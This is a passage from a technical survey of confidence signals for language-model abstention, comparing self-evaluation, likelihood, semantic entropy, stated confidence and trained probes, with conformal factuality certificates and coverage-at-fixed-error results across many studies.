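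Adding retrieval appears to raise coverage more than changing the score does. On HotpotQA at a 20% target, entropy alone gave 5% coverage, and adding retrieval raised it to 74%. Asking the judge whether its own verdict was right, a form of self-evaluation, raised coverage only to 7%. Badshah and colleagues credit the retrieved evidence, but most of the gain came from changing the prompt, because coverage still reached 57% when they used the retrieval prompt without any search results. The empty space for evidence may make the judge more likely to answer "False", which would often be the right verdict if the small model had answered most of these questions wrongly.

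### When people disagree

Jung and colleagues checked whether their cascade of judge models declined the pairs of replies that people disagreed on. They collected three to five human verdicts on each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs and measured the share of verdicts that matched the majority for each pair. At a 90% agreement target, this share averaged 0.90 for the pairs the cascade decided and 0.82 for those it declined. Three to five people choosing at random would average about 0.7, so the gap is larger than it looks. The declined pairs were not significantly more alike in length or wording than the others, so the cascade wasn't just avoiding similar-looking answers.

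These figures also limit how strict a target can be. Even on the pairs the cascade decided, about one in ten individual verdicts went against the majority. If each calibration label comes from one person, as in the main Chatbot Arena data, a judge that always sided with the majority would still err on about 10% of those pairs. Meeting a 5% target would then require a signal that picks out the pairs on which nearly everyone agrees.

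The statistics treat such disagreement like any other label error. If a share ε of the calibration labels is flipped at random, a true error rate r appears as

r + ε(1 − 2r)

With ε at 5%, meeting a 10% target requires a true error rate of at most about 5.6%, and with ε at 10% the judge must make no errors. In one such test, Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of the MT-Bench calibration labels. Coverage fell from 55% to 15% with Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 51% to 47% with Qwen2.5-14B, which had more verdicts with a very low error rate.

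Real disagreement concentrates on close calls, so a signal that detects them can avoid much of it. Factual labels contain errors too, but a better reference answer can correct them. For preferences, collecting several people's verdicts on each calibration pair would make the majority clearer. Where single verdicts are noisy, this could raise coverage by more than the few points that separate the signals on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena.

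## Comparisons on the separate claims of long answers

A short biography can hold 40 separate claims, and a system that declined every biography with an error in it would decline most of them. Methods for long answers therefore work on the parts. A language model splits the answer into claims, a confidence signal scores each one, and the system deletes the claims below a threshold and merges the rest into prose. Coverage becomes the share of claims kept. (Usage varies. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) calls this share "retention" and uses "coverage" for the share of answers with no false claim left.)

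### One wrong claim spoils the answer

The usual certificate comes from Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*:

Pr( no wrong claim remains in the answer ) ≥ 1 − α

To calibrate the threshold, the designer finds the lowest value that would remove every wrong claim from each labelled answer. Suppose an answer has five claims with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.40, and the third and fifth are wrong. It needs a threshold just above 0.80, which also removes the correct claim at 0.70. With 99 calibration answers and a 90% target, the designer sorts the 99 thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. For n answers and a target of 1 − α, the position is ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The threshold that a new answer needs is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order, so it is no higher than the 90th with at least 90% probability. The argument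 holds for any score fixed in advance, and the guarantee is an average over calibration sets. An answer that loses all its claims counts as correct.

The target is a probability for the whole filtered answer and not a required share of right claims, as *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) stresses. This makes it much stricter than a per-claim error rate. If an answer keeps 20 claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, only 82% of such answers are free of errors. Reaching 90% would take a per-claim error rate of about 0.5%. (Real errors cluster in certain answers, which softens the arithmetic.)

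Only the highest-scoring wrong claim in each answer affects the certified threshold, so a signal can rank claims well overall and still keep very few if many answers contain one wrong claim with a high score. Longer answers are more likely to contain such a claim. With few calibration answers, a single wrong claim can determine how much is kept from every future answer. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) uses 30 calibration answers, and its 95% target requires the strictest of their 30 thresholds, which is set by the highest-scoring wrong claim in the calibration set.

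### Agreement across samples against stated confidence

Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4 on 50 inputs from each of three datasets: biographies from FActScore, search queries from Natural Questions and competition problems from MATH. They labelled every claim by hand because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels.

Their main signal, *frequency*, applies self-consistency to individual claims. GPT-4 writes five more answers, then marks whether each one supports the claim (+1), contradicts it (−1) or doesn't mention it (0). They compared the total of these marks with GPT-4's stated confidence, the order in which the claims appeared, a random score, and an oracle that used the labels.

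With frequency as the confidence signal, the share of biographies free of wrong claims rose from about 25% to 80%, while the filter kept around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, where about three quarters of the answers were already free of errors, the filter had to remove about a quarter of the claims to gain 15 percentage points, compared with only about a tenth for a similar gain on MATH. In a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, the filter deleted his birth date and three award nominations but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*.

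Mohri and Hashimoto found both frequency and stated confidence usable and called frequency particularly promising, but they show the gap between them only as curves. With 50 answers per dataset, a single answer shifts the result by two percentage points, so a small gap would mean little. Five samples also give frequency only 11 possible values, and Mohri and Hashimoto broke ties with stated confidence, so the score that did best combined the two signals rather than using frequency alone.

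Their stated-confidence prompt may have made that signal perform worse. GPT-4 had to split the text and rate the claims in one step, reserving 0 for claims that are "very obscure or difficult for anyone to know". That describes how well known a fact is, which is only loosely related to whether GPT-4 got it right.

They also tried a weaker guarantee, that at least a chosen fraction of the claims the system keeps are correct (70% for biographies). The system then removed fewer claims, but they describe the gains as small.

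### Learning a score that keeps more claims

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, trained a score to maximize the number of claims kept under the guarantee. The score is a weighted sum of frequency, stated confidence, the claim's position in the answer, and self-evaluation from a one-letter true-or-false verdict.

Each training step runs a small version of the whole procedure. The algorithm splits the training questions in two, computes the threshold on one half and counts the claims above it in the other. Because the count jumps when a claim crosses the threshold, the algorithm replaces it with a smooth approximation. It then adjusts the weights to raise the count, accounting for their effect on the threshold. The final calibration uses separate questions, so the certificate remains valid.

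The test used medical questions answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo, with 2,354 calibration questions and 500 test questions in each of 100 random splits. At a 90% target, the learned score kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% for frequency alone. The learned weights contributed to this gain, because the score also kept substantially more claims than an equal-weight mix. Some of the gain may also come from breaking ties, since the other signals can separate claims that all five samples support.

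Keeping 39% of the claims still removes most of an answer. For one question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee based on frequency removed nearly the whole reply. Cherian and colleagues therefore offer a second method, which varies the guarantee by question to keep at least 70% of the claims. It kept almost all of the shingles reply, but with only a 63% guaranteed chance that no claim was wrong. Across the medical questions, the guaranteed probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85%.

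Cherian and colleagues collected 8,516 biographies and found that the signals tracked correctness less well on them than on medical questions. With the 70%-style approach, the probability attached to a promise of no errors was seldom above 50%, so their main biography experiments allow up to three false claims. A single threshold for everyone left more errors in the biographies of people whose Wikipedia pages get few views. Letting the threshold depend on page views evened out the error rates by keeping more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones.

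They compared the four signals one at a time only with the varying guarantee. Frequency and self-evaluation appeared to give the strongest guarantees on both tasks, ahead of stated confidence. But on the medical questions, self-evaluation kept markedly fewer claims, so its stronger guarantee may simply reflect shorter answers. (Their description takes the probability of whichever letter the model returned. Unless the code reverses it for "F", a firm "false" would count as high confidence.)

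### Later comparisons at a fixed guarantee

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, ran the broadest later comparison of scores under this certificate. Their setting is easier in one respect, because the model that writes the answer also gets a reference text containing the needed information, such as the person's Wikipedia page. They compared scores from a language model prompted to rate each claim with scores from a small entailment model that checks whether the reference supports the claim.

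At a 90% target on biographies, numerical ratings consistently beat yes-or-no ratings, and averaging five ratings beat using one. Both results fit the earlier evidence on ties, since a yes-or-no rating gives every accepted claim the same score. Asking the model to reason first or to highlight evidence had no reliable effect. Larger raters did better in the Llama family, no better in the SmolLM2 family, and worse in the Qwen3 family.

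The entailment model that reads the whole reference matched or beat the language models' ratings on biographies. Chen and colleagues say it uses less than a hundredth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b. But their own estimates for equal amounts of text imply that gpt-oss-20b uses about 29 times as much, or nearly 150 times as much when five ratings are averaged. The result is strong for systems with a trustworthy reference, but it doesn't apply to a model answering from memory, which has no reference to check claims against.

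Chen and colleagues report that, with every score, the system kept few correct claims at the higher targets and returned many empty answers. In another test, they replaced some of the correct claims with plausible false ones written by a language model. When the calibration answers contained the same share of false claims, the system met its target again, but it returned many more empty answers because the scores couldn't identify the planted claims.

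Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, object to deleting claims because claims often depend on one another, as the steps of a proof do, and removing one can make the rest useless. They instead choose among whole answers, accepting an answer only if the product of its claim scores passes a threshold. On biographies and mathematics, they report more useful answers than deletion gives at the same guarantee. Their scores are another model's stated confidence, which took only a few values, so they add random noise of up to 0.01. The noise lets the calibration reach any target, but it doesn't help separate right claims from wrong ones with the same rating.

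### Making claims vaguer

In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) replace uncertain claims with less specific ones, a method they call *selective abstraction*. For each low-scoring claim, the model writes progressively vaguer versions, such as "born in Warsaw", "born in Poland" and "born in Europe". It rates its confidence in each, and the system keeps the most specific version whose rating is above the threshold.

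Counting claims would treat all three versions as equal, so Goren and colleagues measure coverage as the share of information kept. The information in a claim depends on how many entities fit it:

I(c) = 1 − log(number that fit the claim) / log(number of that type)

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" fits fewer people, so it carries more information (0.39 units) than "born in England" (0.28). Risk is the share of remaining claims that an automated checker finds unsupported by Wikipedia. Limiting this per-claim error rate is a looser standard than requiring an answer with no errors.

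Goren and colleagues compared signals on the 183 biography prompts of FactScore with gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model. They report the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is multiplied by 100 here. Lower values are better.

| Signal | AUROC on original claims | Area, uncertain claims made vaguer | Area, uncertain claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.74 | 44.3 | 60.4 |
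| Average log-likelihood | 0.69 | 52.3 | 71.5 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.35 | 69.4 | – |

Stated confidence beat self-evaluation and every likelihood variant tested, the best of which was average log-likelihood. When uncertain claims were made vaguer, switching from self-evaluation to stated confidence reduced the area by 25 points. Switching from likelihood to stated confidence reduced it by 8 to 11 points, a smaller improvement than the 16 to 19 points from making uncertain claims vaguer instead of deleting them.

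The measure of risk partly favors vaguer claims, because replacing a wrong claim with a trivially true one removes an error and adds a correct claim to the count. In a biography of the director George Cukor by the smaller gpt-oss-20b, the strictest threshold cut risk from 70% to 17% and kept 18% of the information. The remaining text included the statement that Cukor "was an older adult" at the end of his life.

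None of these areas is certified, but Goren and colleagues also give a rule for meeting a chosen per-claim risk with high probability, up to a small tolerance. For each calibration claim, the rule finds the lowest threshold at which the claim or its vaguer replacement is right, then takes a quantile of those thresholds. In their tests, risk stayed close to the target on average but varied between calibration sets. They ran the rule only with stated confidence, so these tests don't show how much each signal would keep at a fixed target.

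### Why the rankings differ

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the papers compared different sets of signals. Goren and colleagues considered only signals that can be computed from a single output, which excludes frequency and semantic entropy. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Mohri and Hashimoto's preference for frequency.

The findings on self-evaluation conflict more directly. Cherian and colleagues found it among the stronger signals, while Goren and colleagues found it worse than chance. The task is unlikely to explain this, because both teams used biographies, but their models and prompts differed more. Goren and colleagues had a reasoning model write one to three sentences about each claim before giving a figure from 0 to 100, while Cherian and colleagues told GPT-3.5-Turbo to give its figures without explanation. Stated confidence may have improved because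 the newer model could think before answering.

The self-evaluation AUROC of 0.35 also looks odd. Reversing the score would give 0.65, so the true-or-false probabilities did carry information about correctness. The low result may come from a prompt that doesn't suit this model. Likelihood was also at a disadvantage, because the claims are reworded pieces of the answer and Goren and colleagues couldn't use the original token probabilities. Instead, they fed the claims back into the model and scored the new wording.

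Sampling methods vary widely in how well they track accuracy, so adding them wouldn't necessarily change the winner. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports rank correlations between an answer's confidence and its factual accuracy for five models. The correlations were 0.29 to 0.50 for a score based on whether other samples avoid contradicting each claim, and 0.06 to 0.42 for one based on whether they imply the claim. The second score had the lower correlation for every model.

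The missing experiment would score the same claims from a recent model by frequency across samples and by the confidence the model states after reasoning, then count how many claims each signal keeps under the same certificate. With five extra samples for each of the 183 FactScore prompts, this would require generating 915 more answers and checking every original claim against the extra answers to its prompt.

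## Risk and coverage measured without a certificate

Most comparisons of confidence signals do not compute a certificate. They rank a model's answers by confidence score and report the share of questions the model could answer before the observed error rate exceeded some level. These figures cover more signals and tasks than the certified ones, and they indicate what coverage a certificate could allow with plenty of calibration data. But they are optimistic, because the comparisons ignore sampling error and usually choose the threshold on the same questions they use to measure the error rate.

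*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* reports 46.3% coverage at a 10% error rate when Qwen-7B judged its own answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 hard school science questions. This coverage corresponds to about 543 answers with at most 54 errors. With 54 errors, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound at δ = 0.05 is 12.3%, so the threshold would fail certification at 10%. It would have passed with 42 errors.

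A stricter threshold would therefore be needed, and how much stricter can be estimated from the study's other figures. The error rate was 12.1% at 50% coverage, so about 17 of the next 43 answers on the list were wrong. If three in ten answers just above the threshold were wrong, dropping another 60 would be enough to pass and would leave coverage at about 41%. The allowance lowers coverage by about five points here, which is small compared with the differences between signals in the same study.

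### Self-evaluation against two kinds of likelihood

The study used five open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. The code picked the multiple-choice option to which the model gave the highest likelihood, either length-averaged or summed, rather than having the model write an answer. For self-evaluation, which the study calls self-verification, the same model judged the option with the highest length-averaged likelihood. The second dataset was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions.

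The table gives coverage at observed error rates of 10% and 20%.

| Dataset and model | Averaged, 10% | Summed, 10% | Self-evaluation, 10% | Averaged, 20% | Summed, 20% | Self-evaluation, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, Qwen-7B | 0.9% | 33.4% | 46.3% | 2.6% | 67.9% | 66.6% |
| ARC, Qwen-1.5B | 0.2% | 9.4% | 9.6% | 0.7% | 24.1% | 26.2% |
| ARC, Phi-2 | 0.2% | 6.1% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 41.2% | 31.7% |
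| TruthfulQA, Qwen-7B | 0.4% | 11.8% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 35.1% | 0.9% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| TruthfulQA, Phi-2 | 0.6% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 12.6% | 1.2% |

Self-evaluation gives Qwen-7B 46.3% coverage on ARC at 10% error, compared with 0.9% for averaged likelihood. Its gain over summed likelihood, which needs no second call, is 13 points at 10% error and disappears at 20%. On TruthfulQA, only summed likelihood gives any useful coverage. Switching between summed and averaged likelihood changed Qwen-7B's coverage on ARC by as much as 65 points, so a paper that reports a gain over "likelihood" needs to specify which version it used.

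Part of summed likelihood's lead over self-evaluation comes from picking better answers. The study grades summed likelihood on the options it picks, which may differ from those averaged likelihood picks. With Qwen-7B on ARC, averaged likelihood picks a wrong option 39.8% of the time, so even a perfect ranking of its picks would leave 24.8% errors at 80% coverage. Summed likelihood left 23.5%, so its picks must be more accurate, and an accuracy of about 69% would fit the figures. The same check leads to the same conclusion for the other two models on ARC. Self-evaluation was therefore applied to the less accurate set of answers. Having the model evaluate the options that summed likelihood picks might well beat both methods, but the study didn't try it.

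Averaging also makes scores harder to compare between questions. Suppose a model gives one of two options a total log-likelihood 4 nats higher than the other. If both options have two tokens, averaging reduces the gap to 2 nats, which gives a confidence of 88%. If both have ten, the gap is 0.4 nats and the confidence is 60%. Summed likelihood gives 98% in both cases. The averaged score therefore partly ranks questions by option length, which may be why its AUROC for Qwen-7B on ARC was only 0.56.

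AUROC would have been a poor predictor of these coverage figures. For Phi-2 on ARC, self-evaluation had a higher AUROC than summed likelihood (0.76 against 0.69) but ten percentage points less coverage at 20% error. For Qwen-7B on TruthfulQA, self-evaluation had a higher AUROC than averaged likelihood (0.67 against 0.59), but coverage stayed below 1%.

The two remaining models, TinyLlama and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, covered at most 1.5% of questions with any score. On TruthfulQA, self-evaluation worsened their ranking, cutting AUROC from 0.56 to 0.36 for TinyLlama and from 0.61 to 0.49 for the DeepSeek model. The study takes the second result as a sign that training a model to reason doesn't automatically improve its self-knowledge. That seems too strong, since the DeepSeek model was trained to reason at length before answering and the test didn't allow that. It picked the right option on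 only 27.8% of the ARC questions, barely better than guessing among four.

The wording of the check also affected AUROC for some models. For Qwen-1.5B on TruthfulQA, a new opening sentence that presented the task as an audit raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.62. On ARC, the same change made almost no difference for any of the three models in the table.

### Ranking answers to the same question

Self-evaluation also does well at the related task of choosing among several answers to one problem. Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, drew 100 solutions to each of 500 competition mathematics problems from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and measured how well four scores ranked the solutions within each problem. Self-evaluation had the best AUROC for both the base model and the instruction-tuned one. Averaged likelihood ranked solutions weakly for the base model and hardly at all for the tuned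 one.

They also put filler text before the verdict, such as a countdown from 50 to 1. With the base model, the accuracy of the top-ranked solution varied by about 9 points depending on the filler, and was highest with the countdown. The AUROC within problems didn't change significantly.

These results don't show that self-evaluation would raise coverage, because applying a threshold means comparing scores across questions. Suppose the right solutions to one problem score 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.3, while every solution to a second problem is wrong and the best of them scores 0.9. Choosing the highest-scoring solution to each problem gives a right answer whenever there is one. But lowering the threshold releases the wrong answer to the second problem first. Cheng and colleagues measured ranking only within problems, so their result is evidence about which answer to return, but not about when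 to abstain.

### Better calibration, same coverage

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, directly measured the coverage of seven open models on questions in 16 African languages. The questions, about 500 per language, were professional translations of English exam questions from MMLU. Coverage was the share of these questions a model could answer when held to its own English error rate, which ranged from 18% for Qwen2.5-32B to 45% for Aya-Expanse-8B. With the probability of the chosen option letter as the confidence score, average coverage was 7.6% (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%).

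Low accuracy accounts for about half of the shortfall. The models were right about half as often in the African languages as in English, so even a perfect ranking would have covered only 51% of the questions. The rest comes from poor ranking. The AUROC was 0.60 in the African languages and 0.82 in English.

Grimbly then recalibrated the scores for each language and model with *Platt scaling*, which fits a smooth rising curve from raw confidence to the observed chance of being right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 43 percentage points to about 5. Coverage on the held-out test questions stayed at 7.5%, because the rescaling kept the answers in the same order.

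Two other signals, self-consistency and stated confidence, did no better. Grimbly tested self-consistency on three models, and it gave zero coverage for all of them at both 10 and 40 samples, most likely because too many of even the unanimous answers were wrong. Stated confidence ranked answers worse than token probability did in both the African languages, where its AUROC was 0.54, and English, where it was 0.71. Machine-translating the questions into English raised accuracy by 9 points and AUROC by 0.06 for the eight models below 32 billion parameters.

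Even the 7.6% coverage is optimistic, since Grimbly chose each threshold in hindsight and says so. Out of 500 questions, that is 38 answers. At an 18% target, up to six of them can be wrong based on the observed error rate alone, but a Clopper–Pearson test at δ = 0.05 allows only two. With a calibration set of this size, a certificate would probably leave very little coverage.

### How the best signal changes with the task

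The broadest comparison across tasks is the 2025 benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, which includes question answering, mathematics, translation and summarization. The table pools these tasks for two base models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, and groups the outputs by length. It gives the prediction rejection ratio, where 0 means a ranking no better than chance and 1 means a perfect ranking.

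| Output length in characters | Summed likelihood | Averaged likelihood | Semantic entropy | Degree, entailment | Self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.74 | −0.51 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.37 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.78 | −0.16 |
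| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 | −0.03 |

For answers of a few characters, likelihood does as well as any signal in the table and needs no extra computation. As outputs get longer, its ranking gets worse, while that of the graph score based on agreement between samples stays about as good. This fits the earlier explanation that likelihood mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording, since a longer output can be worded in more ways. The type of task also changes with length, though, as the shortest outputs are mostly multiple-choice letters and many of the longer ones are translations and summaries.

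The grading may also favor the graph score. AlignScore, an automatic scorer that checks whether one text supports another, graded the outputs in this table, and the graph score uses a similar entailment test. On translation, entailment-based scores clearly won under AlignScore, but no signal clearly won when Vashurin and colleagues graded with COMET, a measure designed for translation.

Self-evaluation was worse than random at every length, although its AUROC was 0.89 for Qwen-7B on ARC. These were base models without instruction tuning, which may be bad at answering questions about their own answers. But self-evaluation also did poorly with the instruction-tuned versions and GPT-4o-mini on two sets of short factual questions, CoQA and TriviaQA. Stated confidence was also clearly worse than agreement between samples on those two sets, but it was better on the multiple-choice questions of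 MMLU. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that a one-letter answer leaves little room for samples to differ. Many answers then tie at full agreement, so even a rough stated figure can add information.

Medical questions give a different result because the models explain their choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) put 1,810 questions from 11 clinical specialties to ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model wrote a full answer that ended in an option letter. Semantic entropy over ten samples ranked answers best overall, ahead of summed likelihood, averaged likelihood and a confidence figure that the model gave in a second step. With DeepSeek-R1-70B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.69 for summed and 0.66 for averaged likelihood.

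The set-up probably helped semantic entropy. Testoni and Calixto grouped the samples by the letter they chose, so differences in wording didn't count, while both likelihood scores covered the whole explanation. They also shuffled the options before each sample, so a model that favors the first option regardless of its content will vary its choices and appear uncertain.

Their results also show why a good AUROC can go with low coverage. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the highest AUROC of all with semantic entropy. In obstetrics and gynecology it answered only 51% of questions correctly, so at a 10% target it could cover at most 57% of them, even with a perfect ranking. DeepSeek-R1-70B, with 84% correct, could cover up to 93%. (The "coverage" that Testoni and Calixto report is something else, the share of questions for which a set of candidate answers includes the right one.)

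### Stated confidence in frontier models

Providers of commercial models often don't reveal token probabilities, which leaves repeated sampling or asking the model how confident it is. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on obscure facts from the PopQA dataset. When the model answered 97% of the questions, 53.3% of its answers were wrong. Keeping only the answers with the highest stated confidence cut the error rate to 32.3% at 56.4% coverage and retained 82% of the correct answers.

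Stated confidence is clearly informative. At the same coverage, choosing answers at random would leave an error rate of about 53% and a perfect ranking about 18%, and stated confidence closed nearly 60% of that gap. Its error rate is still far above 10%, and Zong and colleagues don't report how much coverage would remain at 10%. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the same method cut the error rate from 44.4% to 33.0% at 70.6% coverage.

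Telling the model that it may say "I don't know" gives no such control over coverage. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions with a 22% error rate, while Llama-3-8B answered almost none. Zong and colleagues' own prompt adds principles about honesty and assigns scores of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. At equal coverage, it did better than ranking by stated confidence on Gemini and Llama but slightly worse on GPT-5 mini, where its error rate was 35.5%.

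*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026) covers a wider range of frontier models. Each of 20 models answered 524 questions, then indicated whether to keep or withdraw each answer and whether to bet on it. The two replies combine into a four-level score. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | AUROC | Error, answering everything | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 50% coverage |
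|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 7.3% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.65 | 7.6% | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.62 | 6.3% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.52 | 5.7% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.03 | 14.7% | 18.3% | 29.0% |

On these questions, the first four models meet a 10% target without any score, so the signal matters only for stricter targets. At a 5% target, Sonnet 4.6 seems to allow at least 80% coverage. At that coverage it makes 14 errors in 419 answers, which gives a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 5.2%, so it would fail a certificate at δ = 0.05, though it would have passed with 13 errors.

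The figures at lower coverage are less reliable, because a score with only four levels leaves large ties. If most answers share the top level, the "most confident" 50% are an arbitrary part of the tie, and no threshold could select them. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of its answers, and those were right no more often than the ones it withdrew. The small model Gemma 3 1B had an AUROC slightly below chance, yet its accuracy rose from 60% on all questions to 81% on the top tenth. Cacioli calls the rise a base-rate artefact, but it may also come from the order in which sorting left the tied questions.

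DeepSeek-R1's result is probably an artefact too. The model kept 18% of its answers, of which only a quarter were right, and withdrew the rest, of which 98.6% were right. Reversing its score would give an AUROC of 0.97, far above any other model in the study. It seems more likely that R1 misinterpreted the instruction or the code parsed its replies incorrectly than that R1 could identify its errors so well. Requiring a certificate would have stopped such a system from releasing the bad answers, because the strictest threshold would fail, but a designer who skipped this step would have released mostly errors.

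Two other studies mainly measure calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 frontier models and computed the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a calibrated random guesser. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan, Bien and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. Neither result shows how many questions a system could answer, because coverage depends on how stated confidence ranks the answers, not on its calibration.

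None of these four studies reports coverage at a fixed error rate for a frontier model. The self-verification and African-languages studies report it only for open models with 1.1 to 32 billion parameters, none of which wrote out its reasoning first. The coverage that stated confidence would allow at a 5% or 10% error target therefore remains largely unmeasured for current frontier models.

### Reasoning models and the number of usable thresholds

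Michael and colleagues also found that reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, give more nuanced confidence estimates. If that means more distinct values, it should help with ties. But the figures these models state can still bunch together, even after training aimed at confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) compares two methods that train a model to state its confidence, DCPO and RLCR, with CREDO, which trains a separate numerical readout. On mathematics, the results were:

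| Method | Usable thresholds | Error at 50% coverage | Error at 80% coverage | Error at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREDO, numerical readout | 372 | 1.4% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| DCPO, stated confidence | 22 | 4.2% | 5.9% | 9.1% |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 15 | 4.8% | 9.0% | 12.2% |

These rows imply that at a 5% error rate, the readout would cover between 80% and 90% of the questions, and each of the stated-confidence methods between 50% and 80%. Some of the readout's lead may reflect differences in accuracy, since each method trains the model differently. On programming tasks, half of the answers received the highest confidence value that DCPO produced, so no stricter threshold is available.

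Where token probabilities are available, they can break some of these ties without extra model calls. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) average the confidence scores a model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. If a model would write 90 with probability 0.6 and 80 with probability 0.4, the weighted score is 86. On classification tasks, this raised the area under the accuracy–rejection curve by 2.3 points compared with using the stated score alone.

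*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does certify an error rate for the stated confidence of reasoning models. It computes Clopper–Pearson bounds at 101 thresholds from 0 to 1, with δ = 0.05 split equally among them. Certified coverage rose when a fine-tuning stage called CalibSFT came before reinforcement learning on confidence. Splitting δ this way makes the bounds looser than they need to be for a signal with so few distinct values, and testing the thresholds in a fixed order would have avoided this.

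Signals that don't rely on the model's own estimate have had mixed results. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) tested more than ten trained estimators in high-stakes domains, and the best AUROC was 0.67. Testoni and Calixto used a much simpler method on their clinical questions. They counted the words, word pieces, self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in the model's reasoning, then fitted a regression to 40% of the labelled answers. On the rest, the regression's AUROC was 0.79 for DeepSeek-R1-70B, compared with 0.69 for summed likelihood. For the other reasoning model, s1.1-32B, both methods scored 0.77. Semantic entropy beat both methods on both models, at 0.84 and 0.86, but it needed ten samples per question. The counts came from a single answer and would work with any provider that shows the model's reasoning.

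## Experiments that train or combine scores

Scores based on a model's output can't separate a right answer from a wrong one if the model gives both with the same consistency and probability. A classifier trained on past right and wrong answers might still tell them apart, but training it uses labels that could otherwise help certify the score's error rate.

### Two probes on the same activations

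Phillips and colleagues tested this approach with four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three question sets: TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions based on research abstracts) and MedicalQA (exam questions rewritten to need a free-text answer). For each of 1,000 questions per set, each model wrote one answer at a temperature of 0.1, and a language model marked it right or wrong. The researchers computed semantic entropy from ten more samples at a temperature of 1. They used 700 questions from each set for training, 150 for calibration and 150 for testing.

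They fitted the correctness probe to one layer's activations, recorded just before the first word of the answer, and picked the layer by cross-validation within the 700 training questions.

The semantic entropy probe differs from the correctness probe only in that it is trained to predict whether a question's semantic entropy is above or below the median. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, the correctness probe is trained to score that question as risky, while the semantic entropy probe is trained to score it as safe.

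On TriviaQA, the correctness probe had an average AUROC of 0.80 over the four models, and the semantic entropy probe had 0.75. Semantic entropy, which requires the ten samples, had 0.83, and averaged likelihood had 0.65.

### Errors that the model repeats

The table gives AUROC for semantic entropy, the correctness probe, and a combination of the two.

| Model and question set | Accuracy | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Combined |
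|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 64% | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, BioASQ | 48% | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.702 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MedicalQA | 22% | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B, TriviaQA | 52% | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Qwen3 4B, BioASQ | 40% | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.722 |
| Qwen3 4B, MedicalQA | 23% | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.681 |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 56% | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
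| Gemma 3 4B, BioASQ | 36% | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.761 |
| Gemma 3 4B, MedicalQA | 17% | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.789 |
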